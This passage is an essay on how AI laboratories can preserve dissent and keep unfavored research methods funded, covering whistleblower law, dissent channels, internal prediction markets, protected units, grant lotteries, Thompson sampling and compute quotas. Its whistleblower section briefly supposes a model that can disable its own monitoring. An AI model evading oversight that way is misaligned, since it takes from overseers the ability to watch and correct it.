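California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has a similar focus. It protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. It covers their reports of a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or of a breach of the law's rules for developers of frontier models. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The largest developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and pass reports to directors and officers at least quarterly.

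In the European Union, the AI Act extends the general whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the act. The directive covers contractors and former employees as well as current staff. Organizations must acknowledge an internal report within seven days and normally give feedback within three months.

If a researcher on method B discovers that a model built with method A can disable its own monitoring, the law may protect the researcher for reporting it, although under SB 53 the protection also depends on the researcher's job. The law will usually not protect the same person for arguing that B would make a better product, or even that B is a more promising way to make models safe. Companies would have to extend their own bans on reprisals to cover such arguments.

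### When a rare success is enough

It is hard to tell from the number of objections whether a channel is working. *Dissent in the Foreign Service* (Bird, 1984) reported that use of the State Department's channel had fallen to five messages in a year. Officers blamed fear, while a senior official suggested that the decline might be a sign of success. If staff can persuade their managers informally, few will file a formal objection. Harrison's review of the NRC likewise rejected the number of cases as a measure of effectiveness.

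A busy channel may make it easier for leaders to ignore people. Hannah Gurman, quoted by The Foreign Service Journal (2017), argues that the Dissent Channel let the State Department formally encourage dissent while reducing the threat that dissenters would publicly repudiate its policy. A researcher who waits two months for a polite refusal may have missed the chance to build support among colleagues. Requiring leaders to give reasons and letting colleagues read both the objection and the answer would make it harder to contain dissent this way.

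But a dissent channel can save more time than it takes even if few objections succeed. Suppose a laboratory receives ten objections a year and spends 20 person-days reviewing each, and that one objection in fifty saves a team of 15 from spending 120 working days on the wrong approach. Over five years, the laboratory can expect to spend 1,000 person-days on reviews and save 1,800.

Even then, there is a 36% chance that none of the fifty objections in those five years succeeds, in which case a director might close the channel as useless. The estimate also leaves out what the other 49 dissenters may lose. If they lose promotions, people with good objections will stop filing them, and the laboratory will lose the rare success that makes the channel worthwhile.

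## Internal forecasting markets

In an internal forecasting market, a researcher can object by placing a bet instead of filing a formal dissent, which requires writing out a case, usually signing it, and waiting for a ruling. Staff trade shares in a question such as "Will method B score 80% on the standard test by June 30?" Each share pays $1 if the answer is yes and nothing if it is no, although companies often use play money and give small prizes.

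Someone who thinks B has a 70% chance should buy shares at any price below 70 cents, and someone who thinks it has a 40% chance should sell at any price above 40 cents. Their trades move the price until nobody wants to trade further. If it stops at 62 cents, people read it as a 62% chance. People who bet more have more influence on the price, so it isn't a plain average of everyone's opinion.

### A program that always trades

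On an ordinary exchange, a buyer has to wait for a seller, which can take days if only thirty people have access. The economist Robin Hanson's solution was an automated market maker, a program that always offers to trade at a price it calculates from a formula. Ford and Koch Industries used one in the markets that Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2013) studied in *Corporate Prediction Markets*. Google designed and tested *Arithmancer*, a free program of the same kind, for internal use.

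The formula is the logarithmic market scoring rule:

*C* = *b* ln(sum of exp(*q*ᵢ/*b*))

Here *q*ᵢ is the number of shares the program has sold in outcome *i*, and *b* is a number the sponsor chooses. A trade costs *C* after the trade minus *C* before it. The price of outcome *i* is exp(*q*ᵢ/*b*) divided by the sum of the same term over all outcomes, so the prices add up to 1.

Suppose a question has two outcomes, yes and no, and *b* is 100. The table shows what happens as people buy only yes shares.

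| Yes shares sold | *C* | Price of yes | Total paid by traders | Sponsor's loss if the answer is yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.3 | 0.50 | $0 | $0 |
| 50 | 97.4 | 0.62 | $28.1 | $21.9 |
| 100 | 131.3 | 0.73 | $62.0 | $38.0 |
| 300 | 304.9 | 0.95 | $235.5 | $64.5 |

The first 50 shares cost about $28 and move the price from 0.50 to 0.62. The sponsor can't lose more than 100 × ln 2, or about $69, however many shares people buy.

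The choice of *b* matters most in a small group. If *b* were 10, the same 50 shares would push the price to 0.99, so one enthusiastic person could make a doubtful project look certain. If *b* were 1,000, they would move the price only to 0.51, and the sponsor could lose up to $693. The sponsor also has to set a sensible starting price, because the first trader can easily profit from one that is obviously wrong.

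### Sales forecasts at Hewlett-Packard

Chen and Plott organized twelve forecasts at Hewlett-Packard over three years, nearly all of them about product sales (*Information Aggregation Mechanisms*, 2002). About 20 to 30 people signed up each time. Most worked in marketing and finance, and about five came from the company's research laboratory. The researchers knew little about sales, but they gave the others someone to trade with. Each market opened at lunchtime and in the evening for about a week.

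Chen and Plott divided the possible sales figures into about ten ranges and sold a separate share for each, which gave them a probability for every range. Of the eight market forecasts they could compare with the company's official ones, six were closer to actual sales, although three of those six were almost identical to the official forecasts. In one of the clearer cases, sales came to 220, the market forecast was 230 and the official one was 249.

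The official forecast was a weak benchmark because Hewlett-Packard also used it to set quotas and pay, which gave people reasons to skew their figures. A market may be useful for that reason, but the result doesn't show that it would be more accurate than an honest forecast by the same people.

### Google, Ford and Koch

Cowgill and Zitzewitz had far more data, from markets at Google, Ford and Koch. Google's markets, which ran from 2005 to 2007, were open to all employees and mostly covered the company's quarterly goals. Ford's marketing, engineering and design staff predicted weekly car sales and which new features customers would like. Koch, which makes chemicals and other basic materials, invited 58 employees to bet on prices, economic figures and politics.

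| Company | People who traded | The market's rival | How much lower the market's mean squared error was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 1,465 | Ranges that an expert chose when setting up each market | 27% |
| Ford (sales) | 902, including the features markets | The company's official sales forecast | About 25% |
| Koch | 57 | Ranges and midpoints that an expert chose | 8% to 9% |

The comparison at Ford is the fairest because the experts there took their forecasts very seriously. It is also the least certain, since chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in ten. At Google and Koch, the experts may have put less effort into choosing ranges, and traders could see those ranges before betting.

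The markets did worst on the questions closest to those a research director would ask. Google's staff were much too optimistic about whether projects would finish on time. Cowgill and Zitzewitz estimate that a share that cost 50 cents and paid out if a project met its deadline was worth about 25 cents. Members of the project's own team and their friends tended to bet on success. They may have wanted to impress management or may have believed in their work. New employees were optimistic too. Koch's prices showed almost no such bias, but its staff were betting on events they didn't control.

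The bias in Google's market had largely disappeared by the end of the period. More experienced traders bet against the common mistakes, and people who lost money tended to stop trading. A laboratory would need to run a market for a year or two before it could expect the same improvement, and would have to ask many questions whose answers would be known within a few months.

The CIA, the wider US intelligence community and British government analysts have also run internal markets. Dan Schwarz, who created Google's current market, writes in *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything?* (Asterisk, 2026) that some of these experiments went better than others, but all were small.

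Betting isn't necessarily the best way to combine opinions. *Forecasting Uncertain Events with Small Groups* (Chen, Fine and Huberman, 2001) reports laboratory experiments in which adjusting each person's forecast for their attitude to risk, then combining the forecasts mathematically, did far better than the market price. In *Behind the scenes*, Schwarz, who used to work for Metaculus, a site where people state probabilities without betting, told Collier that the site is probably more accurate than the big public betting sites, though the available data can't prove it. Schwarz added that even the best forecasts about the future of AI are not much better than chance. A laboratory choosing between AI methods should therefore not put much trust in a market price of 0.62, however many people traded.

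### Why companies give them up

Google's first market once worked as its founders had hoped. The company had failed for six quarters in a row to hire a senior executive for a new project, and employees had bet heavily that it would not succeed. At a company meeting, one of Google's leaders joked about being "shocked and outraged by the lack of brown-nosing at this company." Management then changed its plans for the job and filled it the next quarter.

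Cowgill and Zitzewitz know of four other companies where senior managers closed or restricted a market after its prices pointed to trouble with a project. One of those projects became a famous failure. Leaders who already know about a problem gain little from a price that mainly reveals it to their staff. A low price also creates a record that they had been warned. At a publicly traded company, it may count as inside information, and the company would then have to restrict its employees' stock trading or announce the problem early.

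Google's first internal prediction market closed because its founders left and nobody knew what to do with it, Scott Alexander reports in the blog column *Mantic Monday*. *Creating a prediction market on Google Cloud* (Schwarz and Taylor, 2021) reports that its successor, opened in 2020, attracted more than 175,000 predictions from over 10,000 employees. But a summary of Schwarz's 2024 essay *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google* describes difficulty turning those predictions into anything decision-makers could use.

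Yagudin, Sempere and Lifland (2021), in *Prediction Markets in The Corporate Setting*, suggest a simpler reason, that the information may not be worth the resources needed to produce it. If thirty researchers each spend an hour a week trading, the laboratory loses most of one person's working time, and someone still has to write the questions and settle disputes about the answers. A director can avoid some of this waste by stating beforehand how prices will affect decisions, for example by promising an outside review of any project whose price falls below 0.30.

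### AI companies and AI traders

Kubinec's December 2025 newsletter *Prediction markets*, citing The Information, reports that Google and Anthropic both have internal markets where employees bet play money on questions such as when a team will finish a project. A market on whether one training method will work better than another would be harder to run than one on schedules, because people would first have to agree on a test.

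In January 2024, Schwarz's company, FutureSearch, entered AI forecasters in a play-money market, where they did better than most of the human traders even though they ran on models that are now very outdated. Schwarz, who sells AI forecasts, expects AI forecasters to take over much of the work of prediction markets.

AI traders could be especially useful on a restricted project. If only eight people are allowed to see the results, the laboratory could give the same results to several AI forecasters and have them trade around the clock. But forecasters that run on the same model are likely to make correlated errors. If twenty of them bet against B, their bets may reflect one opinion backed by twenty times the play money, and the eight people might not have enough to move the price back. A sponsor could prevent this by making all copies of a model share one account.

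### Does a market keep method B alive?

A market gives the supporters of an unpopular method a way to disagree without arguing with their manager. At Hewlett-Packard, traders saw only an ID number beside each offer. A bet is also more convincing than an assigned critic's objection, because the bettor loses something if the bet is wrong.

This anonymity has limits. In *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows*, Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2008) matched Google employees' bets to where they sat, so a company can find out who bet against a project if it wants to. They found that people who sat within a few feet of each other traded alike. According to ITBusiness.ca's *Google searches for way to improve business decisions*, this was true even of people on different projects, and those who moved desks began to trade like their new neighbors within about six weeks. Thirty traders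 in one corner of a building may therefore have far fewer than thirty independent views.

The price can also harm the method it is meant to protect. Because it is visible all day, everyone always knows which approach is ahead, as they did in the constant-contact groups in the city experiment. Suppose B's price falls to 0.30 and three of its five researchers ask to move to A. B then misses its target because it has too few people, and everyone who bet against it collects. The market looks accurate, but its price helped cause B's failure. A researcher on B who had bet heavily against it would even profit from doing careless work, so team members shouldn't be allowed to bet against their own project.

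Even an accurate price can mislead a director about whether to keep B. Suppose A has a 60% chance of reaching the target and B has 30%. What B adds is the chance that it succeeds when A fails, and this depends on how much the two methods have in common. A laboratory could measure it with one market on four outcomes:

| Outcome | Price if the methods are unrelated | Price if they mostly fail together |
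|---|---|---|
| Both succeed | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| Only A succeeds | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| Only B succeeds | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Neither succeeds | 0.28 | 0.38 |

In the first case, B raises the chance of at least one success from 60% to 72%, and it is probably worth its budget. In the second, B adds only two percentage points, so the laboratory would do better to replace it with something less like A. Separate markets on A and B would show 0.60 and 0.30 in both cases.

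This use of a market supports diversity only if the director also fixes the teams' assignments for a period, so that nobody can leave B in response to its price. If the director can't do that, collecting private estimates and scoring them later, as in the methods for independent judgment, would be safer because the staff would have no price to follow.

### Projects that nobody funds

A market on method B can settle only if somebody works on B. If B has no budget yet, the laboratory can open a conditional market on whether B will reach the target by June 30 if it gets fifty machines. If the laboratory doesn't fund B, it cancels all the trades and returns everyone's money.

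People have little reason to study a project that probably won't get funding. In the market with *b* = 100, suppose the price is 0.50 and a researcher has good reason to think the true chance is 70%. The researcher would buy about 85 shares for $51 and expect to gain about $8. If B has only a 5% chance of getting the machines, the expected gain falls to 41 cents. So the conditional price is least reliable for neglected methods, which are the ones a director most needs to know about.

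The price can also be misleading when people trade actively. Suppose B will soon have a small trial, which is equally likely to go well or badly. B's chance of reaching the target is 60% after a good trial and 10% after a bad one, and everybody knows that the director will fund it only after a good one. The conditional price should then be 0.60. If the director relied on that price to skip the trial and fund B today, B's chance of reaching the target would be 35%.

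Funding some projects by lottery would help with both problems. It would give every conditional bet some chance of counting, and the laboratory could ask about the case where B wins the lottery. This may be too complicated for a small laboratory. Metaculus has tried conditional questions, but Schwarz writes that the people who might use the answers haven't adopted them.

Ford found an easier solution. It had employees bet on whether each proposed car feature would reach a set level of interest in a focus group, and then showed every feature to a focus group regardless of its market price, so it never had to cancel a trade. A laboratory could likewise promise every proposed method a short trial and let people bet on the result. In the 15 days that Cowgill and Zitzewitz could analyze, Ford's employees predicted poorly and greatly overrated features with mixed support. Ford later paid traders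 according to the market's own final price instead of the focus groups' opinions. A laboratory should avoid this, because people then bet on what their colleagues will believe, without a test result to correct them.

### Secret results and public bets

A price reveals information even if nobody publishes the results behind it. If B's price jumps from 0.30 to 0.80, A's team can guess that B got good results. A market open to the whole staff therefore defeats the purpose of sequestering teams. Google left some projects out of its markets because they were too secret, and also left out the goals most relevant to its share price.

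An alternative is to admit only people who already have access to the secret results. This leaves fewer traders, but Koch's experience suggests that a small market can work. Its 57 traders made an average of 220 trades each, compared with 48 at Google and 10 at Ford, and its prices were the least biased of the three. But Koch's traders were betting partly on public information, and members of a small group who have all seen the same secret results have less to learn from one another.

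Staff can also bet on what they know at public sites such as Polymarket, where the stakes are much higher. Google's internal prizes were about $25 to $100 per active trader each quarter. In December 2025, four Polymarket accounts together made over $13,000 by betting that OpenAI would release a new model by December 13. The company released GPT-5.2 on December 11, according to a report on the same page as The Information's *Anthropic in Talks With Samsung to Manufacture Custom AI Chip*. Kubinec doubts that anyone with a job at OpenAI would risk it for a few thousand dollars.

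OpenAI fired an employee for using confidential company information on outside prediction markets, according to a Wired report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. The company did not name the employee or the bets. In other cases, the evidence is a suspicious betting pattern. For example, Ground News' *OpenAI Fires Employee for Insider Trading on Prediction Markets* reports that 13 new accounts bet $309,486 in the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser, though the timing doesn't prove who owned the accounts.

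Alexander argued in a January 2026 edition of *Mantic Monday* that insider trading hurts other traders but should make prices more accurate. That accuracy is a problem for an AI company, because its competitors can read the prices too. Governments face a more serious version of this problem, as Landymore (2026) reports in *Insider Trading on Polymarket Is Revealing Military Secrets*.

An internal market could make such leaks worse. An employee normally knows about the project they work on, but anyone who can see the internal prices has a summary of what the whole company knows about its release dates. A company that runs such a market should therefore ban outside bets on the same subjects and let people see prices only for projects whose results they could already read.

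## Protected exploratory units, quotas and random allocation

Staff can bet on method B, argue for it or file a dissent when their managers drop it, but nobody finds out whether B works unless it gets people and machines. Leaders can reserve these resources by giving a separate unit its own budget, setting aside a fixed share of resources for unfavored work, or making some awards by lottery. None of these options requires hiding method A's results from B's team.

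### Lockheed's Skunk Works

Managers who want a protected unit often cite the Skunk Works, aircraft maker Lockheed's secret design shop. The engineer Clarence "Kelly" Johnson set it up in 1943 to build the XP-80, a jet fighter, and had a prototype ready in 143 days. According to *Managing Lockheed's Skunk Works*, the shop's three most iconic aircraft are the U-2 spy plane, the SR-71 Blackbird and the F-117, the first stealth bomber.

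Johnson's methods became a list of 14 rules in the early 1950s. *The 14 Rules of Skunk Works (aka. "Kelly's Rules")*, which FoAM copied from Lockheed Martin's website, gives the manager "practically complete control" of the program and requires them to report to a division president or higher. The project uses only 10% to 25% as many people as a normal one. The version quoted in Sadki's *Skunk Works* (2015) also lets the manager make quick technical, financial and operational decisions. The last two rules, which Michigan Tech reproduces, restrict outsiders' access and require pay that doesn't depend on how many people someone supervises. Without the pay rule, an engineer could earn more by leaving for a bigger program.

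The rules protect a small team from interference, but they don't create variety. A laboratory that followed all 14 could still have a very fast team working on method A. A team on method B benefits from its manager's control of the money and direct access to the head of the organization, because these stop A's leaders from borrowing B's people whenever A falls behind.

Nobody knows how often such units succeed. Lockheed Martin's *The Skunk Works® Legacy* states that the company still uses Johnson's rules, but Johnson complained that others had "very seldom" followed them, so there are few faithful copies to study. The original unit also had failures that its admirers seldom mention. All four missions that its D-21 spy drone flew over China between 1969 and 1971 failed.

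Studying only the famous protected units can mislead. Suppose a hundred companies set up such units, eighty appoint a strong independent manager, and this makes no difference to the results. If ten units succeed, about eight of them will have an independent manager, and a writer who visits only those ten may conclude that independence caused their success. Comparing them with the other ninety would correct the mistake, because about the same share of those had independent managers, but companies rarely commission histories of failed units.

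### Xerox and the problem of bringing results back

Xerox, the copier company, opened its Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) in 1970, across the country from its main operations. By 1973 PARC's researchers had built the Alto, a personal computer with a mouse and a graphical screen. They also developed the laser printer and Ethernet, which connects computers in an office.

Xerox began selling a large laser printer in 1977, and laser printing earned back PARC's costs many times over, although people often say the company wasted everything its researchers invented. Its salespeople knew how to sell machines that put marks on paper but had no such experience with personal computers. In 1977, Xerox chose a word processor from its own Dallas division over a commercial version of the Alto. It released a successor to the Alto, the Star, in 1981 at about $16,000 per workstation. IBM's first personal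 computer came out the same year for about a tenth of that.

The business researcher Henry Chesbrough traced 35 companies that grew out of Xerox's research. The combined value of those that went public eventually exceeded Xerox's own. But Xerox might not have made that money by keeping them, because the successful ones often had to find a different business model first.

PARC's distance from the main business gave its researchers freedom, but it also left few people at headquarters who wanted what they had made. An AI laboratory could have the same trouble if a small unit shows that B works. The main team will have built its data, tools and careers around A, and switching to B means giving up some of that work.

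### Separate units with shared leaders

Charles O'Reilly and Michael Tushman, who study management, proposed what they call the ambidextrous organization. In it, the exploratory unit has its own staff, methods and culture, but its head belongs to the same senior team as the heads of the established business. That team can move money, people and results between the exploratory unit and the established business.

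"The Ambidextrous Organization" (2004) reported on 35 attempts at breakthrough innovation in 15 business units. More than 90% of the attempts in ambidextrous organizations met their goals. About a quarter of the attempts run inside existing departments met theirs, but none of those run by cross-department teams or by separate units without top-level support did.

Those differences are enormous, and I wouldn't take them at face value. The researchers could see how each project had turned out, and a project that is going well tends to attract senior support, which makes it look ambidextrous. Of the eight projects they followed that switched to this structure partway through, seven improved. That is better evidence, but companies usually reorganize a project when it is doing badly, and some would have recovered anyway.

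Their description of how Ciba Vision, a contact lens maker, managed the connection is more useful than the success rates. The company cancelled dozens of small projects on conventional lenses to pay for six ambitious ones. Each new unit could hire its own people and choose its own methods. Managers' bonuses depended mainly on the company's overall performance, so the heads of the old business could gain from the new lenses even if those lenses might replace their own.

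Nicholas Argyres and Brian Silverman avoided some of the selection problem by studying the patents of about 70 large research-intensive companies. Companies with centralized research produced inventions with a larger and broader effect on later technology than companies where each division ran its own research. This fits the idea that a product division with its own deadlines is poorly suited to exploration, though the comparison doesn't prove that the structure caused the difference.

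A laboratory could plan how to bring B back before it starts the unit. The director might promise that if B beats A by two points on a test both teams have accepted, the next main training run will include B, and two people from B's team will join the main team to make it work. But if the unit and the main team share leaders, the person who can bring B back can also close it.

### Free time for staff

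A quota reserves a share of resources across the whole organization and needs no separate unit. The most famous quotas reserve staff time.

Since 1948, the manufacturer 3M has let its technical staff spend up to 15% of their working time on projects of their own choice. In practice, this is a permission that staff can use without filling in timesheets. The usual example of its success is the Post-it Note. In 1968, the chemist Spencer Silver made a weak adhesive while trying to make a strong one. Six years later, his colleague Art Fry wanted bookmarks that would stay in a hymnal, and used the 15% rule to develop them. 3M launched the product across the United States in 1980, twelve years after Silver's discovery, a delay that few managers reviewing budgets would have accepted for a weak adhesive.

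One product doesn't show what the rule produces on average, and 3M hasn't published figures on the hours spent and products gained. BusinessWeek reported in 2007 that the share of 3M's sales from products less than five years old had fallen from about a third to a quarter. This followed a chief executive's push for Six Sigma, a method for removing variation from a process. The 15% rule stayed in force throughout, so the rule alone wasn't enough to prevent the decline.

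Google's founders told investors in 2004 that they encouraged employees to spend 20% of their time on what they thought would most benefit the company, "in addition to their regular projects." Marissa Mayer, then a Google executive, said in 2006 that half of what the company had launched in the second half of 2005 came from 20% time. Years later, she called it "120% time," because people did it on top of a full job.

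The list of successes credited to Google's 20% time is unreliable. Many accounts include Gmail, but Paul Buchheit, who created it, has said that it was an assigned project. Products also change hands as they grow, so a regular team may be responsible for most of the success of an idea that began in free time. Without a record of the projects that failed, an outsider can't tell whether an hour of free time produced more than an hour of ordinary work.

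If people explore only after finishing a full week's work on A, the organization hasn't reserved any time for exploration. A real quota reduces the resources A gets, and A's managers will notice the reduction.

### Funding that survives an early failure

B also needs enough time. In a 2011 study of American biologists, Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso compared two ways of funding similar scientists. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) typically funded a specified project for three to five years and was unlikely to renew the grant if the project had gone badly. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) supported people for five years at a time, let them change direction and was lenient at the first review. Anyone it dropped got reduced funding for another two years.

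The study compared 73 HHMI investigators with 393 scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes and mostly relied on NIH grants. After weighting the groups to make their earlier records similar, it found these differences:

| Outcome | HHMI investigators compared with the others |
|---|---|
| All publications | 39% more |
| Publications among the top 1% by citations | 96% more |
| Publications that did worse than the scientist's own least-cited earlier work | 35% more |

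The HHMI scientists had more flops as well as more hits, as we'd expect if the funding led them to take larger risks. They also moved into topics that were newer to them. But HHMI had picked them for their promise, and the weighting could correct only for differences that show up in a publication record. HHMI investigators also got more money and prestige, so the study can't isolate the effect of tolerating failure.

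A laboratory experiment that Florian Ederer and Manso published in 2013 removes the selection problem, though the task was far simpler. People ran a simulated lemonade stand for 20 rounds under one of three pay schemes. They started with a previous manager's advice, which gave decent profits, but a different location was much better. By the end, about 60% of the people on a fixed wage were using the best location, compared with 40% of those paid a share of profits in every round and 80% of those paid a share of profits only in the last ten. This last group could lose money in the first ten rounds without reducing their own pay, and still had a reason to find a good strategy.

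For a research team, that suggests a protected first stage with a test at the end. A director might guarantee B's budget for six months, use the three-month review only to help the team, and base the six-month decision on results alone.

### Drawing lots

Someone still has to choose which approaches get this protection, and expert panels don't choose very consistently. Nicholas Graves and colleagues (2011) used the spread of reviewers' scores to simulate repeated decisions on 2,705 Australian grant proposals. They estimated that 9% would always win funding, 61% never would, and the other 29% would win or lose depending on which reviewers scored them.

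In a partial lottery, reviewers reject the weak proposals and the funder draws lots among the rest, sometimes after funding a few clearly outstanding ones. The Health Research Council of New Zealand has used a partial lottery since 2013 for its Explorer Grants, which support unconventional ideas. The Swiss National Science Foundation draws lots only for proposals near the cutoff that its panels can't tell apart. The British Academy began a trial of partial lotteries for its small grants in 2022.

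Applicants seem willing to accept a lottery for risky work. In a 2020 survey of people who had applied for the New Zealand grants, 63% supported a lottery for those grants and 25% opposed it. For other kinds of grant, 40% were in favor and 37% against. Only 126 people answered, and those who had won funding were more supportive than those who had not.

Early reports from the British Academy described applications from a wider range of researchers and institutions. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show whether the funded projects differ more from each other or produce better results, which would take years to measure. A lottery also can't pick an approach that reviewers removed at the first stage, so if the panel prefers conventional approaches, the lottery will draw from a conventional pool.

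Evidence from NIH grants supports giving reviewers' judgment more weight. Danielle Li and Leila Agha (2015) examined more than 130,000 funded grants and found that projects with better review scores produced more publications, citations and patents, even after controlling for the applicants' earlier records. Critics who reanalyzed the data replied that scores predicted little among the best-rated proposals. Together, these findings support using a lottery only among proposals that reviewers cannot reliably rank. In 2025 Alexander Goldberg, Giulia Fanti and Nihar Shah proposed a method along these lines, which sets each proposal's chance of selection using a range of plausible estimates of its quality.

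A lottery also lets the funder learn what the money did, by comparing the winners and losers later, if chance alone separates them. Stories about the Skunk Works can't provide that comparison. A laboratory that draws lots for five projects a year would need many years to learn much this way, but a national funder could do so much sooner.

### Randomness that follows the odds

Choosing at random from everything imaginable would be a bad idea. In the sixteen-box model, Nakajima replaced some of the people following private clues with explorers who ignored the clues, and found that the group did best with no explorers. A box chosen at random holds the prize one time in sixteen, while a box named by someone's clue holds it one time in five. Replacing one of the eight people with an explorer lowers the group's chance of finding the prize from 83.2% to 80.3%.

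Nakajima also analyzed the case of very many boxes and searchers. When searchers see all the clues, choose freely and split the prize, they find it 54.7% of the time, compared with 84.7% when each follows their own clue. The free choosers never open a box named by fewer than two clues, and almost all of the gap comes from cases where exactly one clue named the right box. A quota should therefore go first to approaches with one well-informed supporter, rather than to ideas that nobody has reason to believe in.

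Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933 with medical trials in mind, is a way to let chance follow the evidence. Applied to compute (computing power), it works like this:

1. For each approach, the laboratory uses the record so far to work out which success rates are plausible, and how plausible each one is.
2. It draws one success rate at random for each approach.
3. It gives the next unit of compute to the approach with the highest draw.
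4. It repeats this for every unit, and updates the records as results come in.

On average, each approach gets a share equal to the chance that it is the best. An approach with a short record can get a large share, because its true success rate could still be high.

Suppose the laboratory has 100 units of compute, each enough for one test run. As in the opening example, A has succeeded in seven of ten runs and B in four of ten. A new method, C, has succeeded in one of two. If the laboratory initially considered every success rate from 0% to 100% equally plausible, the chance of being best is now 68% for A, 6% for B and 26% for C. The laboratory could guarantee every live approach at least 10 units, taking any units needed for this from the leader.

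| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record so far | 7 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 1 of 2 |
| Units if the leader gets everything | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Units under Thompson sampling, on average | 68 | 6 | 26 |
| The same with a minimum of 10 | 64 | 10 | 26 |
| Successes in those runs | 32 of 64 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 26 |
| Next 100 units under the same rule | 51 | 39 | 10 |

B succeeded in six of its ten runs, as we'd expect from its true success rate of 60%. Those ten runs are enough to raise its share from 10 units to about 39. It makes sense for C to lose most of its share, since 26 runs have given the laboratory a fair idea of how well it works.

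The rule keeps work on B going while staff can see all these records, and it gradually allocates almost everything to the best approach as evidence builds up, which is what transient diversity requires.

The minimum is there because the calculated odds may be wrong. The formula treats every run as a fair test, so if B failed early because its team hadn't yet learned to tune it, those failures still count against it. But a minimum for every approach leaves less to allocate by the odds, and with ten approaches at 10 units each, nothing would be left. The laboratory therefore needs a rule for retiring approaches, perhaps after two reviews in a row put the chance of being best below 1%.

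Thompson sampling also needs a verifier and fairly quick results. When one run takes four months, a director gets three updates a year, so fixed shares with a review date would be simpler to manage and work about as well.

### How AI laboratories divide their compute

AI companies already spend most of their research compute on work other than the final training runs that produce their released models. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated the cost of these runs at three companies.

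| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute spending | Share that went to final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | Mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | Late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

The estimates have wide error bars. For MiniMax, one video model with an uncertain training cost makes up about 40% of the estimated total for final runs. The figures also measure spending rather than computation. Chips sit idle more often during experiments, so final runs probably accounted for a larger share of computation than of spending.

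The sums have grown quickly since then. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, most of it on R&D and less than a third on serving customers (Downing 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). It spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter alone, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of compute for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget.

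These figures don't prove that the companies explore a great deal, because an experiment doesn't have to test a different approach. The R&D total includes generating artificial training data and what Epoch AI calls "derisking runs," which prepare for a final training run. A company that runs a thousand experiments to find the best settings for A has spent heavily on research but still has only one approach.

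OpenAI has a research staff of about 500. Every one to two months, its research chief, Mark Chen, and a colleague rank about 300 projects and allocate compute accordingly, Chen said in Core Memory's *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025). He said that exploration gets more compute than training the final model does, and that OpenAI had backed reasoning models more than two years earlier, when the idea was unpopular. So a central ranking can protect an unpopular approach if the people doing the ranking believe in it.

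An approach they don't believe in has a harder time. Chen said that people try to make "backroom deals" for chips, and that the hardest decisions are about projects the company can't fund. A senior employee told the Financial Times about feeling like "a second-class citizen to the main bets," according to The American Bazaar. Another called original blue-sky research "quite tough," according to a passage reposted in *Senior staff departing OpenAI as firm prioritizes ChatGPT development*. Chen rejected this and pointed to hundreds of projects that started from the bottom up. Both accounts could be true, since a company can spend most of its compute on exploration while a particular researcher gets almost none.

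Anthropic has a different kind of minimum. Its chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, says in Sozai's *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment* that compute for model development never falls below a certain level, even if that makes it harder to serve customers. This protects research from sales, but the company could meet the minimum by using every unit on A and none on B. Anthropic's researchers weigh the cost of an experiment against its likely benefit to Claude and pass the results to the people planning the big training runs, according to Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence*. This approach is sensible for most work, but it puts a method with remote and uncertain benefits at a disadvantage, as March's account of exploration would predict.

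### What a compute quota should reserve

A chemist at 3M could test a glue with materials from a shelf, and a Google engineer could build a rough version of a website on an ordinary computer. But an AI researcher with a free day each week and no chips can do little more than write a proposal. If a laboratory protects an exploratory team's salaries but lets another team take its machines, the exploratory team can run few experiments.

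AI tools are making this worse. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that these tools speed up engineering by about 1.6 times but overall AI progress by only 1.15 to 1.2 times, partly because experiments still need compute. Researchers who can prepare experiments faster will spend more of their time waiting for machines.

A quota should state what it is a share of. In 2023, OpenAI promised a safety team 20% of the compute it had already secured. If the company's compute triples, that promise covers less than 7% of the total. The laboratory should also count the hours that B's team actually used. Otherwise A's team can borrow the reserved machines during a busy week and return them after B's deadline.

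The size of each block matters as well. Suppose B shows its advantage only in a run of at least 30 units, and its quota is 10 units a week. If unused units expire every Friday, B's team can use its whole quota for a year without running a test large enough to show that advantage. If the team can save units, it can run such a test every three weeks. A director could therefore ask each team for the smallest experiment that would change anyone's mind, and set the quota so that B's team can run its experiment at least once before the next review.

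## Research teams made of AI agents

AI agents now do a growing share of the research at AI laboratories. An agent is a language model that can plan an experiment, write and run the code, read the result and decide what to try next without waiting for a person. A laboratory that needs ten agents usually starts ten copies of one model. The copies have learned from the same text and tend to favor the same ideas, so they may all pick the same method before seeing any results. They also share work much faster than people do, because an agent can read a teammate's whole program and rerun it within minutes.

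But some of the arrangements in earlier sections are easier with agents. A person who has heard that A is ahead can't forget it, but a laboratory can restart an agent with no memory of A. The laboratory can also run the same team on the same problem ten times with sharing and ten times without, a comparison the black hole astronomers didn't have.

### Four agents and one data set

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Athanor*, gave four copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 104 hours to turn a small, raw language model into a useful assistant. The agents' only goal was to maximize the model's average score on six tests. Each agent had eight GPUs (the chips used to train AI models) and could read the others' files.

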